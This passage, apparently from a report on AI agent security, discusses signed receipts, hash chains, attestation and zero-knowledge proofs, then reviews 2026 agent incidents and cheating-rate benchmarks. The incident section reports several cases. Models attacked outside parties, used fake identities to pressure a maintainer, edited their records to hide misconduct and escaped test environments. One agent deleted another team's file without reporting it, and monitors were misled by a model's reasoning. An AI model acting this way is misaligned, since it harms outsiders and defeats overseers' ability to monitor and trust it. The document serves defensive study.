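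Proof of action should let someone who trusts neither company find out what each agent did and on whose authority. Many organisations can't yet do this even for their own agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity vendor Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. When agents delegate to other agents, each may present a valid identity without any record linking it to the person who asked for the work.

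### Building a receipt

The basic unit of evidence is a receipt, a signed record of one action. A policy decision point is a good place to produce it, because it already receives the request and decides on it. For the fraudulent payment, the receipt might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The invoice agent, identified by its own key | Nobody can tell which agent asked |
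| User | The accounts manager who started the task | The source of the authority is unknown |
| Task | Pay today's invoices that match approved orders | Nobody can compare the payment with the assignment |
| Action | Pay 8,400 euros to the account ending in 58 | The record shows a payment but not to whom |
| Policy version | Payment policy, version 12 | A later rule change makes the decision look wrong |
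| Decision | Allowed | A refused request looks like a permitted one |
| Time | 3 March, 09:42 | The order of events is open to dispute |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above | Anyone could have written the record |

The decision point signs the receipt with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the receipt has changed.

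The action field has to include the account and the amount. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) notes that the minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity omit such details. "Allowed" means only that the decision point permitted the payment. To show that the money moved, the company needs another receipt from the payment system or the bank.

Receipts can expose private data, so some systems instead store a hash of the details, which is a short fingerprint computed from data of any length. The log in Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) keeps only the hash of each tool call's inputs. Hashing protects long texts better than short ones. An amount up to 10,000 euros has only a million possible values in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds to find the match. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents such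 guessing. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a different solution, in which the company encrypts the details and can delete them later without breaking the log.

### Chaining three receipts

A signature protects one receipt, but a company could still remove an awkward receipt from the file. A hash chain makes this harder by linking each receipt to the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)),

where r(i) is the receipt at position i, h(i) is the fingerprint stored with it, and H is the hash function.

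In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds a number that stands for the new receipt, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from h(0) = 0. After the fraud, someone tries to hide the changed bank account by replacing 58 in the second receipt with 31, the last two digits of the supplier's real account number.

| Entry | Receipt | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the forgery |
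|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens email **12** | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Changes the account to one ending in **58** | 42 | 15 |
| 3 | Pays **84** hundred euros | 78 | 89 |

The check fails at entry 2, where the log holds 42 but the altered receipt gives 15. If the forger replaces 42 with 15, the check fails at entry 3 instead. The toy function has only 100 possible outputs, so a forger could easily find a false receipt with the right fingerprint. Real systems typically use SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with it.

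### What a valid chain can hide

A forger who changes an entry and replaces every later fingerprint can produce a chain that passes verification. If the receipts carry signatures, the forger also needs the signing key, but the company that keeps the log usually has it. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this weakness in their log. They also found that the log doesn't detect deletions from the end, because entries 1 and 2 remain valid without entry 3.

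The remedy is an outside witness. If the buyer sends its latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening, the auditor will have 78 on file and won't accept a chain that ends in 89. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that without a witness, anyone relying on the log still has to trust its operator. For the same reason, Oswal and Cadeddu want customers to verify records outside the vendor's systems.

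A witness can't help if the record was false when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's scaffolding, then made the scaffolding falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the record after the scaffolding wrote it.

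Records can also have gaps without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, SWE-agent's records were incomplete in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

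Careful reading is a poor substitute for proof of action. In one study, 115 records were each altered in one place, and readers were asked to identify the altered versions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people did worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

### A second writer

Checking the scaffolding's record against a second record of the same run did work. The test environment separately logged the messages between the scaffolding and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Ordinary code then compared the two records, looking for anything that appeared in only one. In a trial whose rules Dai and colleagues had fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 genuine records.

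In a harder case, the scaffolding changed a failed software test to a pass before the model received the result. The ledger of messages therefore recorded the false result, but the ledger of programs exposed it all 11 times. These tasks lasted seven minutes at most. Whoever runs the ledger could still rewrite it, but comparing it with the model provider's records gives a partial check. In the trial, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly.

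An accounts department already has a second record of its payments, kept by its bank. The bank statement lists the 8,400-euro payment and the account that received it, whatever the agent's log contains.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls play this role. Each service would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log that independent witnesses countersign. A hijacked agent couldn't forge such a receipt because it wouldn't have the service's key. But a service could collude with the agent's operator, and a log could return ten valid receipts while withholding ten others. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

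A receipt for an action doesn't prove who authorised the delegation between two companies. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, consider a thief who steals the signing key of the company that receives delegated work, such as the payment company. If only that company signs the record of a delegation, the thief can invent an instruction from the buyer. Requiring both companies to sign prevents this, unless the thief also has the buyer's key. In a local test with a live model, adding this evidence increased the average task time from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

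### Attesting the agent's configuration

A receipt identifies the agent by its key, but the key stays the same if someone replaces the model behind it. Attestation addresses this by comparing what is running with an approved version. Two papers from November 2026 apply attestation to agents, though only Nguyen and Husain's method checks the configuration itself.

ATI is meant for agents that work across organisations. It verifies each agent's identity and certificate, applies access rules to its tool calls, and logs what it allows. ATI's attestation step compares the model, an approved tool and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with recorded values, and refuses the request if anything differs. The threat model includes outsiders, malicious insiders, stolen certificates, compromised partners and tampering with the agent.

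Nguyen and Husain simulated a group of universities and ran 14 kinds of attack on five older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini. Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% and barely changed success on harmless tasks. Attestation made the clearest difference when an attacker swapped the model, raising the share of swaps stopped from 0% to 100%. Without it, the replacement model carried out the task. Attestation also raised the share of altered system prompts stopped from 27% to 100%.

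The share of prompt injections stopped hardly changed, from 51% without the checks to 52% with them. This is expected, because hidden text in an email does not change the model, the tools or the system prompt.

The results come from a simulation on one computer, with the monitor inside the same process as the agents. In the package Nguyen and Husain released for real use, the calling agent's own host reports what is running, so a compromised host can send a false report. Hardware that signs its own measurements would make this harder, but they haven't built that.

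In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li and colleagues extend the term "attestation" to cover behaviour. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent on a supercomputer a signed profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes its task allows. Probes in each machine's operating system record what the agent opens, runs and connects to. Every second, they send signed evidence to a central verifier, which can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or end it. The verifier also compares agents with one another, so it can detect when one agent writes a file that another then sends out.

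The attacker in this threat model can plant text in shared files or compromise a tool, but doesn't control the operating system, the job scheduler or the verifier. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials, typically half a second after the attack began. Between 50 and 519 bytes had leaked by then, which is very little of a genomics dataset but enough for a password. The verifier used under 0.06% of the processor, but the probes slowed constant file reading by 28% in a stress test. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, which are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

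Li and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. A profile for the invoice agent would permit editing supplier records and making payments, so AEGIS would produce signed evidence that the fraudulent actions complied with the profile. In effect, AEGIS enforces limits on behaviour and keeps better records than most systems that do so.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

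The payment company might want proof that each payment was within the buyer's limit, but the buyer would rather not share its invoices. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system for limits of this kind. Applied to the invoice agent, it would start by committing to the amount v:

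C = vG + rH,

where G and H are fixed public values in a mathematical group and r is a secret random number. C reveals nothing about v, and the buyer can't later pretend that it stood for another amount. Anyone can compute 10,000·G − C, which is a commitment to 10,000 − v. The buyer's software then proves that both v and 10,000 − v lie between 0 and 2³² − 1.

For 8,400 euros, the second number is 1,600, so the proof works. For 12,000 euros, it would be −2,000, which becomes an enormous number outside the range in the group's arithmetic, so the proof fails. One way to prove that a number is within the range is to commit to each of its binary digits separately and show that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which. A more compact method, called Bulletproofs, cuts the time to produce the proof from 749 milliseconds to about 6.

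Each proof applies to one request, so an agent can't reuse an old one. The company's compliance team signs the limit, because a hijacked agent could otherwise set its own limit of a billion euros and truthfully prove that it had complied.

The published costs vary enormously with what the proof covers. They come from different machines, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Evidence | Time to produce | Time to check | Reported by |
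|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by the receiving service | 0.45 ms | 0.28 ms | Figuera |
| Delegation signed by both companies | 3.7 ms | 5.0 ms | Liu and Yu |
| Zero-knowledge proof that a number is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | Gopalakrishna |
| Zero-knowledge proof that a model's output matches a rerun | 174–750 ms | 1.3 ms | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a 13-billion-parameter model's whole computation | About 15 minutes | Not given | Earlier work that Gopalakrishna cites |

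Proving that an agent stayed within a spending limit is practical today, but proving that a large model computed its answer correctly is far too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds. Some rules, such as requiring that a message be suitable for the client, can't be proved this way at all because they can't be reduced to arithmetic.

The proof covers the number the buyer committed to, which might differ from the one in the buyer's accounts. Gopalakrishna ties the proof to an attestation of the program that read the number, but has tested this only with a mock attestation service that provides no real security. A proof also doesn't show that every payment went through the check. If the agent can reach the bank another way, payments made that way will have no proof attached.

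In *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, the vendor o1Labs describes how a fund could show an investor that its trading agent had stayed within agreed limits, without revealing its positions. Proofs from several agents would be combined into a single receipt. The proposal includes no measurements. o1Labs says the receipt would prove that the enforcement point applied the policy, but not that the agent decided well. It also says that ordinary logs are enough when only the operator needs convincing.

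### What auditors already ask for

Much of this would be familiar to a financial auditor. International auditing standards distinguish between occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record includes every event. Auditors test completeness by starting from independent sources, such as a bank's confirmation, and looking for each item in the company's books. Dai and colleagues do much the same for an agent by comparing two ledgers.

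Zhao and colleagues apply the approach to a constructed example. A firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent emails a document to the press after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no matching entry in its log. If that log is complete, this one email disproves the claim as the firm's written policy defines it. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence covering every email, from a source the agent can't edit. If the server's log for that hour had been lost, the verdict would be "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues prove, under a simple model, that signatures and hash chains on the agent's own log cannot supply the missing evidence.

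Zero trust already requires much of the data that proof of action needs. In NIST's model, the policy engine logs each decision, and the seventh tenet calls for collecting as much information as possible. But none of the tenets requires a log that exposes tampering or that another company can verify. Similarly, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically but, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes, doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. This duty starts in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. An ordinary invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

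Evidence shared across company boundaries establishes more. In the supplier's dispute, a delegation signed by both companies would show that the buyer's agent specified the account ending in 58, and a receipt from the bank would show that the money went there. An outsider could then conclude that the payment company had followed its instructions, without searching either company's systems or relying on either one's version of events. Contracts and law would still determine who should bear the loss.

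### Whether proof is essential

Supporters of proof of action sometimes treat it as the foundation of trust in agents. In *From Security to Proof of AI Trust*, an article from the security vendor Thales, Shende (2026) proposes that agents sign a statement of what they are about to do and why. The signature "will not guarantee wisdom, but it will guarantee attribution". This slightly overstates what a signature proves, because it identifies only a key, and someone may have stolen the key or misled the agent that uses it. For example, the invoice agent could be misled into signing a false statement that the supplier had changed banks.

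Oswal and Cadeddu describe a related limit. If an attacker has replaced part of an agent's software, the log can be "an accurate account of a compromised thing behaving legitimately". If every action must wait for its log entry to be signed, requests queue behind the end of the chain. Signing a little later avoids the queue but leaves a period in which someone could alter the record unnoticed. Verification can also fail silently. Oswal and Cadeddu's own verifier once checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

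Good evidence is most useful after something goes wrong. If the receipts connect the hostile email to the account change, the accounts department can search for every record the agent edited after reading mail from that sender and stop any pending payments. Without that connection, staff might have to phone every supplier. Reliable receipts also make it riskier for employees and operators to misuse an agent and blame the software, although they don't deter a hijacked agent.

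Proof of action is therefore close to essential when companies that don't trust each other let their agents exchange money or instructions. A company with one invoice agent and nobody outside to convince can get most of that evidence from a well-protected log and its bank statements. For that company, a two-day hold on payments to changed accounts would protect the 8,400 euros better than any receipt.

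## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Most of the agent incidents that organisations disclosed in 2026 happened during security tests, in which someone had told the agent to break into something, so they are a poor guide to how often an accounts department's agent will go wrong. But several disclosures are detailed enough to judge which controls would have prevented the harm and which would only have revealed it. Here, strict zero trust means that an agent can reach only the systems its task needs, and that a policy decision point checks every request, including requests to systems outside the organisation.

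### The AISI test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could attack simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which agents had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

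AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) points out that nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

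UK AISI knew which agent it was running and allowed it onto the open internet. GitHub could authenticate the accounts the agent used, but the people they supposedly represented didn't exist. The accounts could propose changes to the public project, as anyone can, but a maintainer had to accept them. This old control, which Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege, stopped the attack, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

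AISI's own systems were never in danger, because the agents ran in virtual machines isolated from the rest of its infrastructure and none tried to break out. NIST's third tenet concerns access to "enterprise resources", and organisations usually apply zero trust to protect what they own, but in this case the people who needed protection were outside AISI. A list of permitted download sites would have protected them, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

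A behavioural bound that allowed downloads but blocked posting to outside websites would also have worked, and it would have cut an unplanned link between runs. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Proof of action would not have prevented the misconduct, but the case illustrates its purpose. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI could reconstruct events from its own transcripts, but no one read them in time. The misconduct began on July 25, and general network monitoring raised the alarm on July 28. The team then stopped every run within an hour.

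### When the model knows the right answer

Whether intent verification would have worked depends on who does the verifying. In AISI's October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the GitHub attack in simulation. When an agent's run gets too long, the scaffolding replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

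After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit section to the summary telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Operators would normally put such a ban in the agent's instructions, so this result may understate how well a ban works.

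Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked after saying, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A company therefore learns little about how an agent will behave by interviewing it before deployment.

The same result is mildly encouraging for checkers that run separately from the agent. If a fresh copy of the model recognises the harm, software could run each risky action past that copy first and block any it judged harmful. Working on the task seems to be what impairs the agent's judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, and that these always favoured continuing. For example, it cited a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too.

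Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Later models did better in a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models suspected this far more often, which may be why they behaved well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

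When the two models did not complete an attack, Mythos 5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A company that removes such obstacles should therefore expect more attacks from a model like Mythos 5.

### Four tests that went online by mistake

Anthropic has also assessed four incidents in its own security tests. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As in the AISI test, the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

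The most serious incident again involved Mythos 5. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database. The database authenticated the credentials correctly, but they belonged to someone else. Hardware-bound credentials, which Anthropic's zero trust guide reserves for its highest tier, would have made that theft much harder. Running the test without internet access would have prevented the whole incident.

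In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Nobody had specified which systems were in scope, so a checker comparing the model's actions with its instructions would have had little basis for judging whether the attack was allowed. A list of permitted targets would have made the scope clear. In replays, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

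An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it concluded that the accounts were real. Its stopping may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. A working way for an agent to abort a task is an easy control to add, but the debate over zero trust tends to overlook it.

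Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught all three reliably. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two. A monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic was testing its own products on cases it already knew about, but the results support withholding the agent's explanations and reasoning from the checker.

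Anthropic had also misjudged the incidents at first. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. It later concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Anyone who tries to verify an agent's intent from its written reasoning could make the same mistake.

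The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. A second search covered roughly 481 million. The evidence had existed for about seven months, and making it tamper-evident would not have helped Anthropic find it sooner.

Anthropic believes none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it has added a control that doesn't depend on isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model unexpectedly gets internet access or aggressively probes its environment. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In zero-trust terms, it is a policy enforcement point that takes behaviour into account.

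### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped a controlled test environment. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

OpenAI had authorised the agents to take the test but not to leave the test environment. Its agents got past a boundary, whereas AISI had left access open on purpose and Anthropic had done so by accident. The case is therefore weaker evidence that tighter access rules are enough, because a rule doesn't work if the software enforcing it has a flaw. Intent monitoring looks better here than in the other cases, since by OpenAI's account its monitor of written reasoning would have issued an alert in time if it had been running.

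### The false police tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude acting on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

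The missing control was on Anthropic's side. Stronger authentication by the police would have been a poor remedy, since a site for tips about murders has to accept messages from strangers. A rule that let the agent read websites but not submit forms would have stopped the tip, and so would a list of permitted sites. A checker would probably have flagged the tip too, unless the task called for one. A signed receipt would have revealed the tip only if somebody had looked, and a daily list of every form submitted to an outside site would have shown the same thing without cryptography.

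Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is ordinary isolation, which is older than zero trust and closer to the firewalls of the 1990s than to zero trust's practice of deciding whether to allow each request.

### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is by far the costliest of these incidents and the only one carried out by criminals. The FBI attributed it to North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported that Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

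Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element of the attack was the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI.

This supports the view that agent security is an extension of existing practice, since criminals have long used fake recruiters and patient preparation. But the number of new steps doesn't show how much they mattered. Binance had an ordinary security problem if the thieves could have succeeded without the tool, but if the tool gave them access they couldn't have got otherwise, that one new step made the theft possible.

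The thieves apparently didn't steal any private keys, so the withdrawals presumably carried genuine signatures. Strict zero trust would have limited the thieves' access through the tool, but whether that would have saved the money depends on how much they needed that access. Requiring separately signed customer requests, as in the IWAP protocol, would probably have blocked the withdrawals. If that had failed, a cap on withdrawals would have limited the loss.

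### Which controls were missing

The table gives a judgement for each incident with enough published detail. "Prevented" assumes that the control worked as designed.

| Incident | Strict zero trust | Intent verification | Behavioural bounds | Proof of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the AISI test | Prevented | Probably prevented, if a separate checker did the judging | Prevented by a ban on posting to outside sites | Revealed |
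| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Prevented | Prevented by live monitors, missed by one that read the reasoning | Prevented by a ban on publishing software | Revealed |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | Prevented by a list of targets | Uncertain, because nobody had stated the scope | Deletions prevented by an approval rule | Revealed |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Uncertain, because the agents got past a boundary | Probably revealed in time to stop it | Uncertain, for the same reason as zero trust | Revealed |
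| False police tip | Prevented | Probably prevented | Prevented by a ban on submitting forms | Revealed, if anyone had looked |
| Binance theft | Limited what the tool could reach | Prevented if customers had signed requests separately | Loss reduced by a cap | Revealed |

Critics of zero trust are right that valid credentials and known identities didn't prevent any of this harm. AISI and Anthropic knew which agents they were running. The security vendor's database received working credentials, and so, presumably, did Binance's withdrawal system. Companies that think of zero trust mainly as strong authentication should reconsider in light of these cases.

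Defenders of zero trust can reply that authentication is only part of it, and that in four of the six incidents the agent had access its task didn't require. The agents in the AISI test needed to download tools, but not to post code or open accounts. Intent verification might also have stopped some of these actions, but it would have required difficult judgements about models that were producing persuasive false reasons. Narrower access would have made those judgements unnecessary, so the defenders have the better argument for these incidents.

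It is less clear how far that argument extends beyond them, because published incidents are a selected sample. Anthropic could find its cases because it stores and searches hundreds of millions of transcripts, and AISI considers disclosure part of its job. A company whose invoice agent has paid a thief has good reasons to keep quiet and may not know that hidden text was the cause. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. But METR collects cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, which seems to exclude agents misled by hostile emails.

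The sample also omits successful defences. When Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations, it found that models had used several sandbox misconfigurations without compromising anything outside. Nobody would count those as incidents, but they are evidence that layered isolation works.

The selection of published cases probably makes zero trust look more effective than it is. Most of the cases come from test environments, where an operator can cut off the internet and still get much of the work done. The invoice agent has to read suppliers' emails and make payments to do its job, so its operator can't use the control that would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents. The incidents are good evidence about agents with more access than they need, but they provide little evidence about agents whose work requires dangerous access.

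### What cheating rates add

Testing many models on the same tasks avoids some of this selection. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a score for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

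| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable, Opus and Grok come from InternetUA. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company should check the figure for the exact model it plans to use instead of relying on the developer's reputation.

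Two agents with identical credentials and permissions can differ nearly eightyfold in how often they cheat, so choosing a model is a security decision. Zero trust offers little guidance on it. Under zero trust, the choice is secondary because a good policy should work whatever the agent does, but few companies have policies that good.

The cheating rates don't measure resistance to attack, because nobody tries to hijack the agent in these scenarios. Gray Swan tests prompt injection separately. An agent that never cheats might still follow instructions hidden in an invoice. The rates also count all cheating equally, whether the agent games a test or deletes a colleague's work, so they can't be converted into an expected loss.

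A low rate also doesn't guarantee good conduct in other settings. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the concern that minor cheating predicts serious misconduct. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study that gives this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave worse in other ways. But the absence of minor cheating isn't equally strong evidence of good conduct. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the model with the best score, attacked outsiders in nearly a third of simulations, more often than previous OpenAI models did. A difficult hacking challenge may bring out conduct that an ordinary office task doesn't.

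Controls outside the model can reduce the damage from cheating, too. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, an article for the security company Cogent, Dang describes telling five leading models to cheat and then applying one fixed policy to their tool calls. Successful cheats fell by roughly 79%, though Cogent has an interest in that result. In the case of the deleted file, a shared store that let each agent delete only its own team's files would have protected the other team's work, whichever model was running.

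## How standards bodies have treated the question

During 2026, standards bodies and security agencies mostly adapted the rules organisations already follow to cover AI agents, rather than writing separate ones. But they also produced threat lists and an incident definition that apply only to AI, and some of these apply only to agents. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in their work, though these bodies don't usually rule on what counts as a discipline.

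### What NIST asked

When NIST asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, it noted that organisations were already using both zero trust and "novel approaches". It focused on risks that come from the model inside an agent and set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. It divided the model risks into attacks through hostile data or training, backdoors planted in a model, and harm from a model that nobody has compromised. Most of the year's published incidents fell into the last category.

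NIST asked commenters which threats to agents are "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", which existing guidelines are most relevant, and whether any established practices "may not be appropriate" for agents. It told commenters who were short of time to prioritise nine questions, including these.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5) that commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that worries about security are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but "will require adaptation". They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

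NIST had asked commenters for novel threats, so their agreement about novelty is weaker evidence than it looks. The finding about adaptation is more informative, because NIST had invited commenters to say that existing practices don't suit agents, and they commonly said instead that those practices need changes.

### Who answered

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a think tank's review of the docket, counts "over 80 substantive comments". Counting this way requires a judgment about which comments qualify, but it avoids giving a one-line message the same weight as a long technical report, as the docket's total does. The figure of over 600 responses that also circulates comes from a separate NIST consultation on agent identity.

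According to the institute, the most common position among commenters was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. It lists Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade associations ITI and USTelecom, and the research centre CSET among those who wanted additions for agents instead of a parallel framework. But it also finds that commenters treated agents as "categorically different" from both traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and the ability to take many steps at machine speed.

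These positions are compatible because a company can believe that agents need new expertise and still prefer a supplement to a familiar framework over a new one. The preference for extension is therefore good evidence about what kind of rulebook companies want, but little evidence about whether agent security is a distinct discipline.

A few commenters put more emphasis on what is new about agent security. Perplexity asked for new security abstractions. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists, also responded. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), a post on the consortium's blog, describes securing agents as in many ways "fundamentally different" from past challenges. Academics have less commercial interest in this question than vendors do, although a new kind of problem can also justify research funding.

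Industry filings are a self-selected sample of expert opinion, and companies with policy staff can respond more easily than a small firm dealing with an agent's mistaken payment. Large suppliers have also spent years fitting their products to NIST's existing frameworks and would have to redo much of that work for a new one.

The institute's summary suggests that many commenters recommended something close to what they sell. Okta, an identity vendor, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposed an operations centre that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. These may all be good ideas, but the number of commenters who recommend a control partly reflects how many companies sell it.

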